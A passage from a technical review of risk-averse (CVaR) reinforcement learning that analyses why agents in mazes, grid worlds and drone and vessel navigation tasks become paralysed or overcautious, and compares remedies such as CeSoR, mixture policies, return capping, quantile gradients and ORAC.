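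### Successes that never entered the update

The training record shows how the agent got stuck. At the start, when its actions were nearly random, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short route, about 10% reached it by the long route, and about 20% didn't reach it. GCVaR then learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50% around the 15th update. No long-route episode was among the worst 5%, so none contributed to an update.

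After about ten updates, the worst 5% of episodes in most batches all ended at −32. By the 30th batch, about 90% of all episodes reached neither the target nor the guard. This is a 0.9-tail barrier, for which the exponent in Theorem 1 is −578.

The agent took the long route most often around the 15th update, when most batches already had no gradient. The route became rare after that, although nothing in the returns discouraged it. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the changes after the tenth update to Adam's leftover momentum, which suggests that the agent drifted away from a good policy rather than learning to avoid it.

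The agent failed completely in the final tests, with a mean return of −32. During training it sampled actions from its policy, so it sometimes reached the target by chance, but in the tests it always took the most probable action. Its policy resembled that of the successful CeSoR agent in the lower-left part of the maze, since both had learned to keep away from the guard. However, it had not learned the rest of the way to the target in the upper part.

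The learning signal is missing here because the update leaves out the successful behaviour that the agent samples. A spurious cost estimate cannot be responsible, because GCVaR has no cost critic and uses the actual returns of complete episodes. Nor can a cost-first update, since the guard's payment is part of the reward and the agent has no separate cost limit. McCarthy and colleagues used a version of this maze with both a cost limit and cost critics, so the same diagnosis does not automatically apply there. Greenberg and colleagues also got −32 from an agent trained with a quantile-based critic, so the problem is not confined to policy gradients.

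### Showing the optimiser both success and danger

Greenberg and colleagues propose CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk optimisation) as a remedy. They point out that an episode can go badly because of the conditions, such as an expensive guard, or because of the agent's choices, such as wandering. A cautious agent should prepare for bad conditions, but it still needs to see what good choices achieve. GCVaR selects episodes by return alone, so it cannot separate the two causes.

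The first part of CeSoR lowers the risk level gradually. At update $m$ out of $M$, the agent uses

$$\alpha' = \max\Bigl(\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Bigr).$$

With $M = 250$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\alpha'$ starts close to 1, falls to 0.525 at update 100, and stays at 0.05 from update 200. While $\alpha'$ is near 1, each update uses almost every episode, so a tail barrier would have to cover nearly the whole batch to prevent learning.

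The second part over-samples risky conditions. A sampler controls the average payment and the probability that the guard is present. After each batch, it refits these two numbers to the episodes with the lowest returns, generally the worst fifth. It then draws 80% of the next batch from the resulting harsher maze and 20% from the original one. To correct for this, each episode gets a weight equal to its probability in the original maze divided by its probability in the harsher one.

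Greenberg and colleagues tested each part separately. With over-sampling alone, the agent was as blind to successful episodes as GCVaR, because a larger guard penalty does not bring those episodes into the worst 5%.

With the gradual schedule alone, the agent learned from long-route episodes but came to prefer the short route, which is reasonable while $\alpha'$ is high because the short route has the better mean return. By the time $\alpha'$ was low enough for the guard's payments to matter, the agent had stopped trying the long route and could no longer learn it. A warm start from an ordinary policy-gradient agent has the same problem. In both cases the learning signal is again missing, this time because the agent doesn't sample successful episodes on the safe long route.

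So the agent has to see the long route succeed, which the schedule makes possible, and at the same time have a reason to prefer it, which comes from the over-sampling. How the over-sampling does this is less clear than it seems, because exact weights would cancel its effect on the average gradient. Some of the extra caution may arise because CeSoR clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. Where the clipping takes effect, harsh episodes keep more influence than they would have in the original maze.

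CeSoR also helped in two tasks where GCVaR was too cautious without being paralysed. In a driving game with $\alpha = 0.01$, GCVaR stayed so far behind the car it was supposed to follow that its CVaR was worse than that of an agent trained to ignore risk. In a task about allocating servers to user requests, GCVaR ran eight servers at all times. CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand surged, which reduced its average cost by 33% and its CVaR cost by 17% relative to GCVaR. Waiting times vary continuously, so an exact tail barrier probably does not explain the eight servers. GCVaR's small share of usable data may matter more.

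The main practical limitation is that the sampler needs control over the conditions. A simulator can easily generate an expensive guard, but many real environments don't allow this kind of control.

### Remedies that do not control the environment

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, start from the idea that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. Their policy is a mixture,

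$$\pi(a|s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a|s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi^n(a|s),$$

where $\pi^n$ is a risk-neutral policy, $\pi'$ is an adjustable one, and the weight $w(s)$ depends on the state. CVaR policy gradient trains $\pi'$ and $w$. The risk-neutral part can learn from every stored episode, including the successful ones, and it brings the agent to the goal often enough to remove the flat tail.

They tested this on a simplified 6-by-6 maze, where the goal is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A red cell replaces the guard, and its reward has the same mean as any other step but a standard deviation of 30. Plain CVaR policy gradient failed at $\alpha = 0.1$, and its gradient was zero most of the time. The mixture agent learned to take the long path, with $w$ high only near the start, where the safe and risky routes separate. However, they had given the agent a precomputed risk-neutral policy, so in this maze it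 did not have to discover how to reach the goal.

In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the mixture agent learned its risk-neutral part during training. Luo and colleagues added large random rewards for landing on the right half of the ground, and the agent landed more often on the left while earning about as much as a risk-neutral agent. When they trained the risk-neutral part beforehand and froze it, the agent did worse. They suggest that the frozen network had seen too few states near the cautious path to be useful there.

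A different approach is to change the returns. *Return Capping* keeps all the episodes but limits how much a good one can count, and *Return Capping* (2025) reports significant improvements over standard CVaR policy gradients in several environments. The method comes from another way of writing CVaR,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_y \Bigl\{\, y - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(y - R,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

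If $y$ is fixed at a cap $c$, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the mean of $\min(R, c)$.

Suppose the cap is 0 in the Guarded Maze. An episode that never reaches the goal counts as −32, and one that takes the long route in 16 steps or fewer counts as 0. A six-step short route counts as 0 without a guard, but large payments bring its average down to about −4.7. These capped returns rank the three behaviours correctly, and there is no plateau because each additional success raises the average. The cap is hard to choose because its ideal value is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return under the best policy, which nobody knows before training. In the method's original experiments, some environments were sensitive to the minimum cap.

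Luo and Delage keep the CVaR gradient and add a second one based on quantiles. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below $\alpha$, so they maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\bigl[q_\beta(R)\bigr],$$

where $q_\beta$ is the $\beta$-quantile and $\omega$ sets the balance. The two terms have the same value, so the best policy doesn't change. Their advantage is that a critic can learn quantiles step by step from all the data, including the successful episodes.

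An exact gradient of the second term would also be zero on the plateau, since the terms are equal. The method can therefore help only through how it estimates that gradient, which is by comparing outcomes state by state. Outcomes in the tail can vary from a state close to the goal even when the tail for the whole episode is flat. Luo and Delage have no proof that their method converges from an arbitrary start, so the evidence for it is experimental.

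Luo and Delage used almost the same small maze, with $\alpha = 0.1$, only 20 episodes per update and ten random seeds. Plain CVaR policy gradient failed again. A method by Kim and Min, which reweights rewards by the predicted probability that the episode will end in the tail, made some progress at first and then failed. Return capping earned high returns, but with some seeds it did not settle on the long path, even though Luo and Delage supplied the ideal cap. The quantile-gradient agent quickly found the long path and kept to it. Luo and Delage left out the mixture policy here because it would have started with the solution to the risk-neutral problem.

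In their version of LunarLander, with $\alpha = 0.2$, only the quantile-gradient agent landed on the safe side nearly every time. The mixture policy did only slightly better than plain CVaR policy gradient.

*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which is about choosing when to stop a process and collect a reward, also lowers the risk level gradually. It combines this with a soft penalty at each time step and needs no additional critic. The paper proves a finite-time stationarity result for updates at a fixed tail level, but a zero gradient is not generally evidence of a good policy. The stuck agent in the Guarded Maze also has a zero gradient.

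### Robots that finish near the origin

Luo and colleagues also report what looks like the same failure in two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They rewarded each robot for moving away from its starting point in either direction, but added heavy noise to the reward beyond a certain distance on one side. A cautious robot should go the other way. With plain CVaR policy gradient at $\alpha = 0.2$, both robots always finished close to their starting points, while the mixture policy moved them away from the noisy side.

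Tail barriers are a less convincing explanation here, because distances vary continuously and exact ties among the worst returns should be rare. Each batch had only 15 episodes, which left three in the tail, and that may be too few to learn from. The comparison also lacks an ordinary policy-gradient agent, so risk aversion may not be the cause. Luo and colleagues used a stronger algorithm, SAC, as the risk-neutral baseline for these robots because basic policy gradients do poorly on complex tasks. Luo and Delage later dropped both robots from their tests after observing that policies can earn high returns while wandering near the origin. A final position close to the start is therefore weak evidence that the robots were paralysed.

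## Quantile-based agents that avoid danger but do not seek the goal

GCVaR got stuck in the Guarded Maze because it learned only from its worst episodes. A distributional agent learns the whole distribution of returns, so it also learns from the episodes that reach the goal. However, it can still ignore the good outcomes when it chooses an action.

### Choosing an action by its worst outcomes

Many of these agents use an implicit quantile network (IQN), a design that Dabney and colleagues published in 2018. For any state $s$, action $a$ and level $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the network estimates $Z_\tau(s,a)$, the $\tau$-quantile of the return still to come. To act at risk level $\alpha$, the agent draws $K$ levels at random between 0 and $\alpha$ and chooses

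$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_{\tau_k}(s,a), \qquad \tau_k \sim U[0,\alpha].$$

This is the fixed CVaR rule from the grid worlds, with learned quantiles in place of exact ones. Suppose an agent in a maze has these estimates for two actions:

| Quantile of the remaining return | Head for the goal | Stay by the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| 30% | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.7 |
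| 70% | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| 90% | +0.7 | −0.6 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the agent averages all five rows, which gives +0.16 for heading to the goal and −0.70 for staying, so it sets off. At $\alpha = 0.4$ it averages only the lowest two rows, which gives −0.50 for heading to the goal and −0.75 for staying, so it still sets off. At $\alpha = 0.2$ only the 10% row counts, and the agent stays because −0.8 is better than −1.2. It would stay even if the other four outcomes of heading to the goal were worth +100 each.

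Whether the agent should stay then depends only on the 10% quantile for heading to the goal. If its true value is −0.7 and not −1.2, the agent should go. The same error of 0.5 changes the average over all five rows by only 0.1. In general, an error confined to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes affects a CVaR agent $1/\alpha$ times as much as a mean-maximiser, which is a factor of 100 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The network is also trained less in that range, because IQN training normally draws quantile levels evenly from 0 to 1, and only 1% of them are levels that an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ uses.

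Successes can still raise the low quantiles indirectly. Training shifts the quantile estimates for each move towards the reward plus the discounted quantiles of the next state. From a cell beside the goal, one move almost always reaches it, so even the low quantiles of that move are high. The low quantiles then rise for moves into that cell, and the effect spreads back towards the start. But this can't begin until the agent has reached the goal, and it takes repeated visits to spread.

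A distributional agent can also be right to avoid a risky option. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a small grid where one cell has the better average outcome but high risk, and another is safe. When $\alpha$ is small, the trained agent goes to the safe cell, which is the optimal policy for the CVaR of the whole return.

### Agents that stay by a wall in a lava grid

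*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) compares IQN-CVaR, which applies the low-quantile rule, with its own method on a small grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner, two steps from a patch of lava, and has to go round the lava to reach the goal. Each step gives a reward of −0.035. Reaching the goal gives +1, falling into the lava gives −1, and either one ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 40 steps. A random action replaces the agent's chosen action with probability 10%, so the short path along the lava is dangerous.

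Their method, ACReL, trains the agent against an adversary that manipulates this randomness. The adversary can multiply the probability of any possible next state, but the product of its multipliers over an episode cannot exceed a budget of $1/\alpha$. If the random action is equally likely to go in each of four directions, a particular wrong move has a 2.5% probability. At $\alpha = 0.04$ the budget is 25, so the adversary could raise this to 62.5% once, using up its budget. Godbout and colleagues prove that the agent's best policy against the strongest such adversary is also the one with the best CVaR.

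They trained both methods for 5 million steps at $\alpha = 1$, 0.04 and 0.01, with ten random seeds each. They also computed the optimal paths, which stay farther from the lava as $\alpha$ gets smaller.

ACReL and IQN-CVaR both learned slightly overcautious policies at $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. At $\alpha = 0.04$, ACReL came closer to the optimal path than IQN-CVaR. Risk aversion can't explain the excess caution at $\alpha = 1$, which is the risk-neutral setting. However, these descriptions come from maps averaged over ten runs, which blend small detours with complete failures.

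The individual runs are more informative. Godbout and colleagues counted a run as failed if the agent walked to a wall and stayed there until time ran out:

| Failed runs out of 10 | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.04$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Staying by the wall is overcautious at all of these risk levels. It returns −1.4, whereas walking straight into the lava returns −1.07. The difference equals the penalty for more than nine steps, and random moves will rarely delay the walk into the lava by that much.

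Godbout and colleagues think the failed agents were unlucky. An agent that observes only its own coordinates has to reach the goal by chance the first time. If it rarely does, it may learn to avoid being pushed into the lava without learning to seek the goal.

They also expected an agent that hadn't found the goal to walk into the lava, because that was the better of the two remaining options. That is true for undiscounted returns, but discounting can reverse it. With a discount factor of 0.98, for example, staying for 40 steps is worth −0.97 and walking into the lava −1.05. An agent trained with this discounting would prefer the wall if it hadn't found the goal, which may be why the failed runs ended there.

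The failures at $\alpha = 1$ support the bad-luck explanation, because those agents were not risk-averse. For IQN-CVaR, these failures also dropped from four to one when training was twice as long, which gave the agent more chances to find the goal.

Bad luck in finding the goal explains the failures less fully at $\alpha = 0.01$. The gap between eight failures and four is weak evidence by itself, since two settings with the same failure rate would differ by at least that much about one time in six. But Godbout and colleagues also tried a version of the grid with half as many random moves, where the optimal paths for 0.04 and 0.01 were identical. IQN-CVaR learned this path at 0.04 but not at 0.01. An agent exploring at random is equally likely to find the goal at either setting, so relying on a smaller tail seems to have made learning harder.

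This could have happened because the network estimated the worst 1% of outcomes badly, or because the agent's successes were too unreliable to show up in the worst 1%. Godbout and colleagues suggest it could also have happened because IQN-CVaR is not guaranteed to converge for risk-sensitive objectives. Separating these explanations would have required recording how often each run reached the goal and comparing the predicted low quantiles with actual returns. The best explanation for the failures at $\alpha = 1$ is still that the agent rarely found the goal, but the cause at $\alpha = 0.01$ remains unknown.

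### Distributional agents in the Guarded Maze

In an appendix to their Guarded Maze study, Greenberg and colleagues tested QR-DQN, a distributional agent that learns a fixed set of quantiles. The risk-neutral version had a mean return of 3 and a CVaR of −73 at $\alpha = 0.05$, similar to the results of the ordinary policy-gradient agent that takes the short route.

Greenberg and colleagues then kept the training risk-neutral and applied the low-quantile rule only when the trained agent chose its actions. The mean return fell to −32, the score for never reaching the goal, and the CVaR was −39, so the agent apparently still met the guard sometimes. They call this policy noisy and seemingly meaningless.

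Each quantile depends on what the agent will do next. The estimate for a first step along the long route describes an agent that takes this step and then acts risk-neutrally. From many positions near the start, such an agent would turn back and cross the guarded zone. The long route can therefore look almost as dangerous as the short one, even though an agent that kept to it would never meet the guard. The estimate is wrong for the cautious agent, although it may be accurate for the risk-neutral one.

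Using the low-quantile rule during training as well removes this mismatch. The agent's mean and CVaR were then both −32, the same as GCVaR's, and its inaction is not justified caution either.

Greenberg and colleagues argue that the cause is the same blindness to success that affects GCVaR, but their gradient argument only partly applies to quantile-based agents. Theorem 1 relies on every episode in the batch having a weight of exactly zero, which stops learning. A quantile critic doesn't stop in this way, because a return above its current estimate of the 5% quantile still raises that estimate, though only weakly.

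The plateau carries over, because an action's 5% quantile stays at the value of failure until fewer than 5% of episodes fail. Unlike GCVaR, the critic can also learn from single steps near the target, where success is almost certain, and pass that value back to earlier steps. The theorem does not rule out escaping the plateau this way.

A missing learning signal therefore plausibly explains the behavior of the agent trained with the low-quantile rule, but Greenberg and colleagues have less evidence for this explanation here than in the case of GCVaR. They traced which episodes entered the updates for their policy-gradient agents, but reported only final returns for the distributional agents. They also did not check the predicted quantiles against real outcomes. Payments to the guard are rare and vary widely, so a badly estimated tail could have contributed.

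### A vessel that fails without stopping

The same mismatch between training and use occurs in a larger navigation task. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) simulated a surface vessel that has to reach a goal among obstacles and vortices. The vessel detects obstacles with sonar but cannot observe the currents. The team trained an IQN risk-neutrally and lowered $\alpha$ only at deployment.

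In the easiest setting, the vessel reached its goal in 92.7% of episodes at $\alpha = 1$, 92.0% at 0.75, 54.7% at 0.5, and 30.7% at 0.25. The average successful trip also slowed from 35 seconds at $\alpha = 1$ to 83 seconds at $\alpha = 0.25$. In the hardest setting, the success rate fell from 73.3% to 17.3%.

Hardly any of these failures were stalls. In the easiest setting at $\alpha = 0.25$, only 1.3% of episodes timed out. Zhang and colleagues count nearly all the other failures as collisions, a category that includes leaving the area. The published rates therefore do not separate vessels that hit an obstacle from those that drifted away from the goal until they crossed the boundary, and only the second group is paralysed in the sense used here.

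In the easiest setting, the true risk does not justify this behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the low-quantile agent failed in more than two thirds of its episodes, so its worst quarter consists entirely of failures. The risk-neutral agent failed in only 7.3%, so about 70% of its worst quarter consists of successes. The risk-neutral agent therefore almost certainly does better even on the low-quantile agent's objective. The comparison is inconclusive in the hardest setting, where the risk-neutral agent failed in slightly more than a quarter of episodes.

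Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the rule, which discards the upper three quarters of the distribution. The mismatch seen in the Guarded Maze may matter as much. At each step, the network predicts what will happen if the vessel makes one move and then steers risk-neutrally past the obstacles. Moving away from the obstacles delays the predicted danger, and discounting gives a later collision less weight. The agent may therefore move away, repeat the comparison at the next step, and move away again. Testing this would require retraining the network with $\alpha = 0.25$ throughout and checking whether the vessel then reached its goal.

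Their own agent, PAIQN, varies the quantile weights during training, but the variation fades until training is almost risk-neutral. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it did even worse than the ordinary IQN, with 8.7% success in the easiest setting. It reached 97.3% with a different rule that keeps all the quantiles and gives the low ones slightly more weight. These weights typically differ from equal weights by about 10%, so this agent is only mildly cautious.

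### Drones that run out of time

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, reduced the mismatch by drawing a new $\alpha$ for every training episode. Their agent flies a nano drone through a cluttered space. It receives the drone's position, the distance to the goal and readings from four lasers, so it can miss an obstacle that lies between the beams. They tested each risk level in 100 simulated layouts with 12 obstacles:

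| $\alpha$ | Reached the goal | Collided | Neither | Average navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| 0.75 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 8.6 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |

The "Neither" column gives the share of episodes left after subtracting the two published rates. These episodes ran out of time, which is the only other way an episode can end, and Liu and colleagues confirm that time-outs become more common at low $\alpha$.

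Between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, collisions fell by 24 percentage points and time-outs rose by 22, while the success rate hardly changed. Many of the time-outs may have been slow flights that would have arrived eventually, because the limit was 20 seconds (200 steps of 0.1 seconds) and the average navigation time at $\alpha = 0.1$ was already 18.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the unfinished flights got, which would show whether the drones had stopped.

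The agent also flew a real drone in three rooms with obstacles it hadn't seen in training. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it reached the goal in all 15 flights. At $\alpha = 1$ it was faster but crashed in five of 15, so true risk best explains most of the drone's caution. In simulation, the average return was also higher at $\alpha = 0.1$ (20.4) than at $\alpha = 1$ (16.3). The risk-neutral rule should do best on average when the estimates are accurate, so the network probably overestimated the returns of the fast routes, and the low-quantile rule partly corrected for this.

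Drones without risk aversion can also run out of time. In Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of the same task, DQN, which learns only average returns, reached the goal in 40% of episodes, collided in 24%, and did neither in the remaining 36%. An IQN at $\alpha = 0.5$ did neither in 24% of episodes.

When Liu and colleagues placed a U-shaped obstacle in a real drone's way, the drone got stuck in the corner at every risk level they tried, including with a version of the agent that adjusts $\alpha$ during flight. They think the agent had rarely encountered such obstacles in training. To get out, the drone would have to fly away from the goal for a while, but an agent that acts only on its current readings has no memory that it already tried the corner. Caution does not explain this case, because the risk-neutral agent got stuck too.

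## A cost-limited agent that takes neither path through a maze

In the mazes described so far, every penalty was part of the reward. To test Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an algorithm that limits the CVaR of its cost, McCarthy and colleagues rebuilt the Guarded Maze with a separate cost signal and a cost limit. One path through the maze always stays within the limit, but WCSAC failed to learn it in 11 of 20 runs.

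### A path that always meets the limit

The rewards for steps and for reaching the goal are unchanged, but an episode now lasts at most 100 steps. The short path costs 20 if the guard is present and 2 otherwise, while the long path always costs 4. The agent must keep the CVaR of its total cost ($\alpha = 0.05$) at or below 5. McCarthy and colleagues tried two versions, one with the guard present in 15% of episodes and the other in 10%.

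When the guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7. When the guard is present in 10%, the average is 3.8. An agent that limits only its average cost may therefore take the short path. But the guard is present in more than 5% of episodes in both cases, so the worst 5% of trips on the short path all have a cost of 20.

| Behaviour | Mean cost, 15% guard | Mean cost, 10% guard | CVaR of cost at $\alpha = 0.05$ |
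|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 4.7 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Long path | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Never arriving, and avoiding both cost blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The long path always stays within the cost limit. In the original maze, it earned a mean return of about 2, compared with −32 for never reaching the goal, so the true risk cannot justify taking neither path.

One of McCarthy and colleagues' formulas implies that the agent averaged the worst 95% of costs. The short path would then have scored 4.8 or 3.9 and met the limit. But the successful agents learned the long path, so the training code presumably averaged the worst 5%.

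### How WCSAC weighs cost

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built the algorithm on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay buffer, learns from them repeatedly, and gives the policy a bonus for staying somewhat random. WCSAC adds a critic that predicts the distribution of future cost. Apart from the randomness bonus, the policy maximises

$$Q_R(s,a) - \lambda\,\bigl(Q_{C,\alpha}(s,a) - d\bigr),$$

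where $Q_R$ is the predicted return, $Q_{C,\alpha}$ is the predicted CVaR of cost, and $d$ is the limit.

The type of cost critic affects how cautious the agent becomes. In a 2023 paper, Yang, Simão and colleagues found that a critic that assumes a Gaussian distribution may underestimate cost, while one that learns quantiles leads to more conservative behaviour. McCarthy and colleagues used an implicit quantile network in the maze.

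The multiplier $\lambda$ also depends on the critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) explains that WCSAC adjusts $\lambda$ according to the critic's estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too small. Overestimates can instead keep an agent frozen. If the agent stays put and incurs no cost, $\lambda$ would normally shrink to zero, but it keeps rising if the critic wrongly predicts a cost above 5.

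In the maze, the long path earns about 34 points more than never arriving and incurs a cost of 4. If its predictions are correct, the agent therefore prefers the long path as long as the multiplier $\lambda$ is below about 8.5. If the critic predicts a cost of 10, the agent prefers to stay put once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.4. A very high multiplier could stop the agent for a while even without a prediction error.

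### What happened in the failed runs

McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times for 500,000 steps. They compared WCSAC with SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only the average cost, and with their own Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC):

| Guard present | Agent | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | – |
| 15% | WCSAC | 6 of 10 | 308,000 |
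| 15% | ORAC | 10 of 10 | 230,000 |
| 10% | SAC-Lagrangian | 0 of 10 | – |
| 10% | WCSAC | 3 of 10 | 425,000 |
| 10% | ORAC | 8 of 10 | 263,000 |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path, which a limit on average cost allows. McCarthy and colleagues write that WCSAC can get stuck and take neither path, and they illustrate this with one example. Their table shows only how many WCSAC runs succeeded, and they give no breakdown by run, so some of the 11 failures may have ended differently.

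McCarthy and colleagues mention one place where agents got stuck. In early experiments, agents settled in the upper right corner and didn't explore the long path enough, so the researchers added a bonus of +1 in that corner to encourage exploration of the path. This only makes sense if an agent can collect the bonus only once. If it received the bonus at every step, it could earn more than 50 points by sitting in the corner until the episode ended, and paralysis would be the best policy. ORAC learned the long path in 18 of 20 runs, which suggests that agents could collect the bonus only once.

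The failed runs were probably stuck, not just slow. The step averages count each failure as 500,000 steps, so the successful WCSAC runs must have averaged about 180,000 steps with the 15% guard and 250,000 with the 10% guard. The failed runs had at least twice that long to finish. By the same calculation, ORAC's successful runs averaged 230,000 steps with the 15% guard and about 204,000 with the 10% guard. ORAC therefore appears faster with the 15% guard only because none of its runs failed.

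WCSAC failed more often when the guard was rarer. The true risk gives no reason to expect this, because each path's CVaR is the same in both versions and the short path's average cost is lower with the rarer guard. However, the difference between six successes and three could easily be chance, since two settings with the same success rate would produce a gap at least this large in this direction nearly one time in five.

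If the effect is real, it may be because a rarer guard takes longer to discover. An agent that crosses the guarded block 20 times has a 12% chance of never meeting a guard that appears 10% of the time, but only a 4% chance if the guard appears 15% of the time. In the meantime, the agent may settle on the short path and stop trying the long one. If so, it has no route to the goal once it learns to avoid the guard. Something similar happened in the original maze when Greenberg and colleagues lowered the risk level gradually without over-sampling the guard.

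### Exploring as if the uncertain actions were good

ORAC is WCSAC with a different way of collecting data. It trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. When it explores, it assumes that uncertain actions will bring more reward and less cost than the critics predict on average.

For reward, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation between the critics to their mean:

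$$\hat Q_R(s,a) = \mu_R(s,a) + \beta_R\,\sigma_R(s,a).$$

For cost, it subtracts a multiple from each predicted quantile $k$,

$$\hat q_k(s,a) = \mu_k(s,a) - \beta_C\,\sigma_k(s,a),$$

and averages the quantiles in the bad tail to get $\hat Q_C$. In the maze, $\beta_R$ is 3 and $\beta_C$ is 2, with two critics for each signal.

ORAC then adjusts the weight on cost at each step:

$$\bar\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C(s,a))\bigr).$$

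The weight falls when the optimistic cost is below the limit and rises when it is above. Finally, ORAC shifts the centre of the policy's action distribution from $\mu_T$ to

$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \delta\,\frac{\Sigma_T\, g}{\lVert g\rVert_{\Sigma_T}}, \qquad g = \nabla_a\bigl[\hat Q_R - \bar\lambda\,\hat Q_C\bigr]_{a=\mu_T},$$

where $\Sigma_T$ is the variance of the policy's actions and $\delta$ controls the size of the shift. The gradient $g$ points towards actions with a better optimistic score. The shift shrinks to zero over the course of training, and the rules for updating the policy and critics are the same as in WCSAC.

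Suppose the two cost critics estimate the worst-case cost of a move towards the long path as 5 and 9. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 2, so the optimistic cost is 7 − 2 × 2 = 3. If $\lambda$ is 1, then $\bar\lambda = \max(0,\, 1 - (5-3)) = 0$. The agent ignores cost for this step and explores towards higher reward.

If both critics predict 7, the optimistic cost is also 7. The weight on cost rises to $1 - (5-7) = 3$, so ORAC favours lower cost more strongly than WCSAC would. Optimism about cost can therefore offset an overestimate only when the critics disagree about it.

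### Whether an overestimated cost trapped the agent

McCarthy and colleagues think WCSAC gets stuck because it overestimates the cost of the long path and explores too conservatively. Such an error could plausibly persist. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, overestimating costs generally discourages exploration, and an agent that avoids the long path gathers no new evidence about it. The maze also leaves little room for error, since an estimate more than 25% too high makes the long path appear to break the limit.

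However, McCarthy and colleagues report no critic predictions for the maze, so their results don't include an accuracy test. A high prediction might also be correct for the policy the agent has at the time. Suppose an agent sets off on the long path but, because its actions are still partly random, ends up crossing the guarded block instead in one episode in ten. With a 10% guard, 1% of its episodes cost 20 and the rest of its bad tail costs 4. The CVaR is then

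$$\frac{0.01 \times 20 + 0.04 \times 4}{0.05} = 7.2.$$

This is above the limit of 5, even though the critic is accurate. To meet the limit, the agent has to take the short path on less than about 3% of trips. An accurate critic can therefore make an agent less likely to practise the long path because the agent has not yet practised it enough.

The failures could also come from a missing learning signal, if the agents rarely completed the long path and so had few successes to learn from. The signal would be missing for a different reason than in GCVaR, the policy-gradient agent in the original maze, whose updates left out every successful episode. WCSAC's reward critic learns average returns from all kinds of episodes, and its replay buffer holds a million steps, twice the length of training, so it never discards an early success. A missing signal fits the agents that settled in the corner,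 since McCarthy and colleagues tried to help them by adding reward and left the cost unchanged.

ORAC's results show that changing the exploration method helps. Across the two guard settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 runs and WCSAC in nine. If the agents were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would occur about three times in a thousand. But ORAC is optimistic about reward as well as cost, so these results can't establish whether it helps by correcting the agent's cost estimates. It may help the agent discover that the long path has a low cost, or it may just get the agent to the goal more often.

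McCarthy and colleagues ran ablations that varied one setting at a time, but these don't separate the possibilities. They used PointButton1, the level-1 button task for the Point robot, where the agent was not paralysed. They tried $\beta_C$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and $\beta_R$ at 2, 4 and 5, but never set either to zero. Average returns stayed between 13.6 and 14.0. A more direct experiment would train two more agents in the maze, one with $\beta_R = 0$ and the other with $\beta_C = 0$. If the agent with $\beta_R = 0$, which is optimistic only about cost, were no longer paralysed, overestimated cost would be a much stronger explanation.

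Some indirect evidence suggests that the method of estimating risk matters. McCarthy and colleagues also tried WCSAC with a different way of calculating CVaR, which Kim and colleagues had developed to make optimisation easier. This version never found the solution to the maze in any of the conditions tested. However, the change affects more than the accuracy of the risk estimates, because the policy and critics also have to learn an additional input. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra difficulty of optimisation.

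### Larger tasks where caution reduces the reward

The newer way of calculating CVaR worked better on the Point robot. McCarthy and colleagues set the cost limit at 10, shortened episodes to 400 steps and made each step cover more simulated time. In the table below, the CVaR uses the agent's own $\alpha$, or 0.5 for SAC-Lagrangian:

| Agent | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 CVaR of cost | PointButton1 return | PointButton1 CVaR of cost |
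|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 29.4 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 33.8 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| ORAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.1 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 32.8 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.7 |

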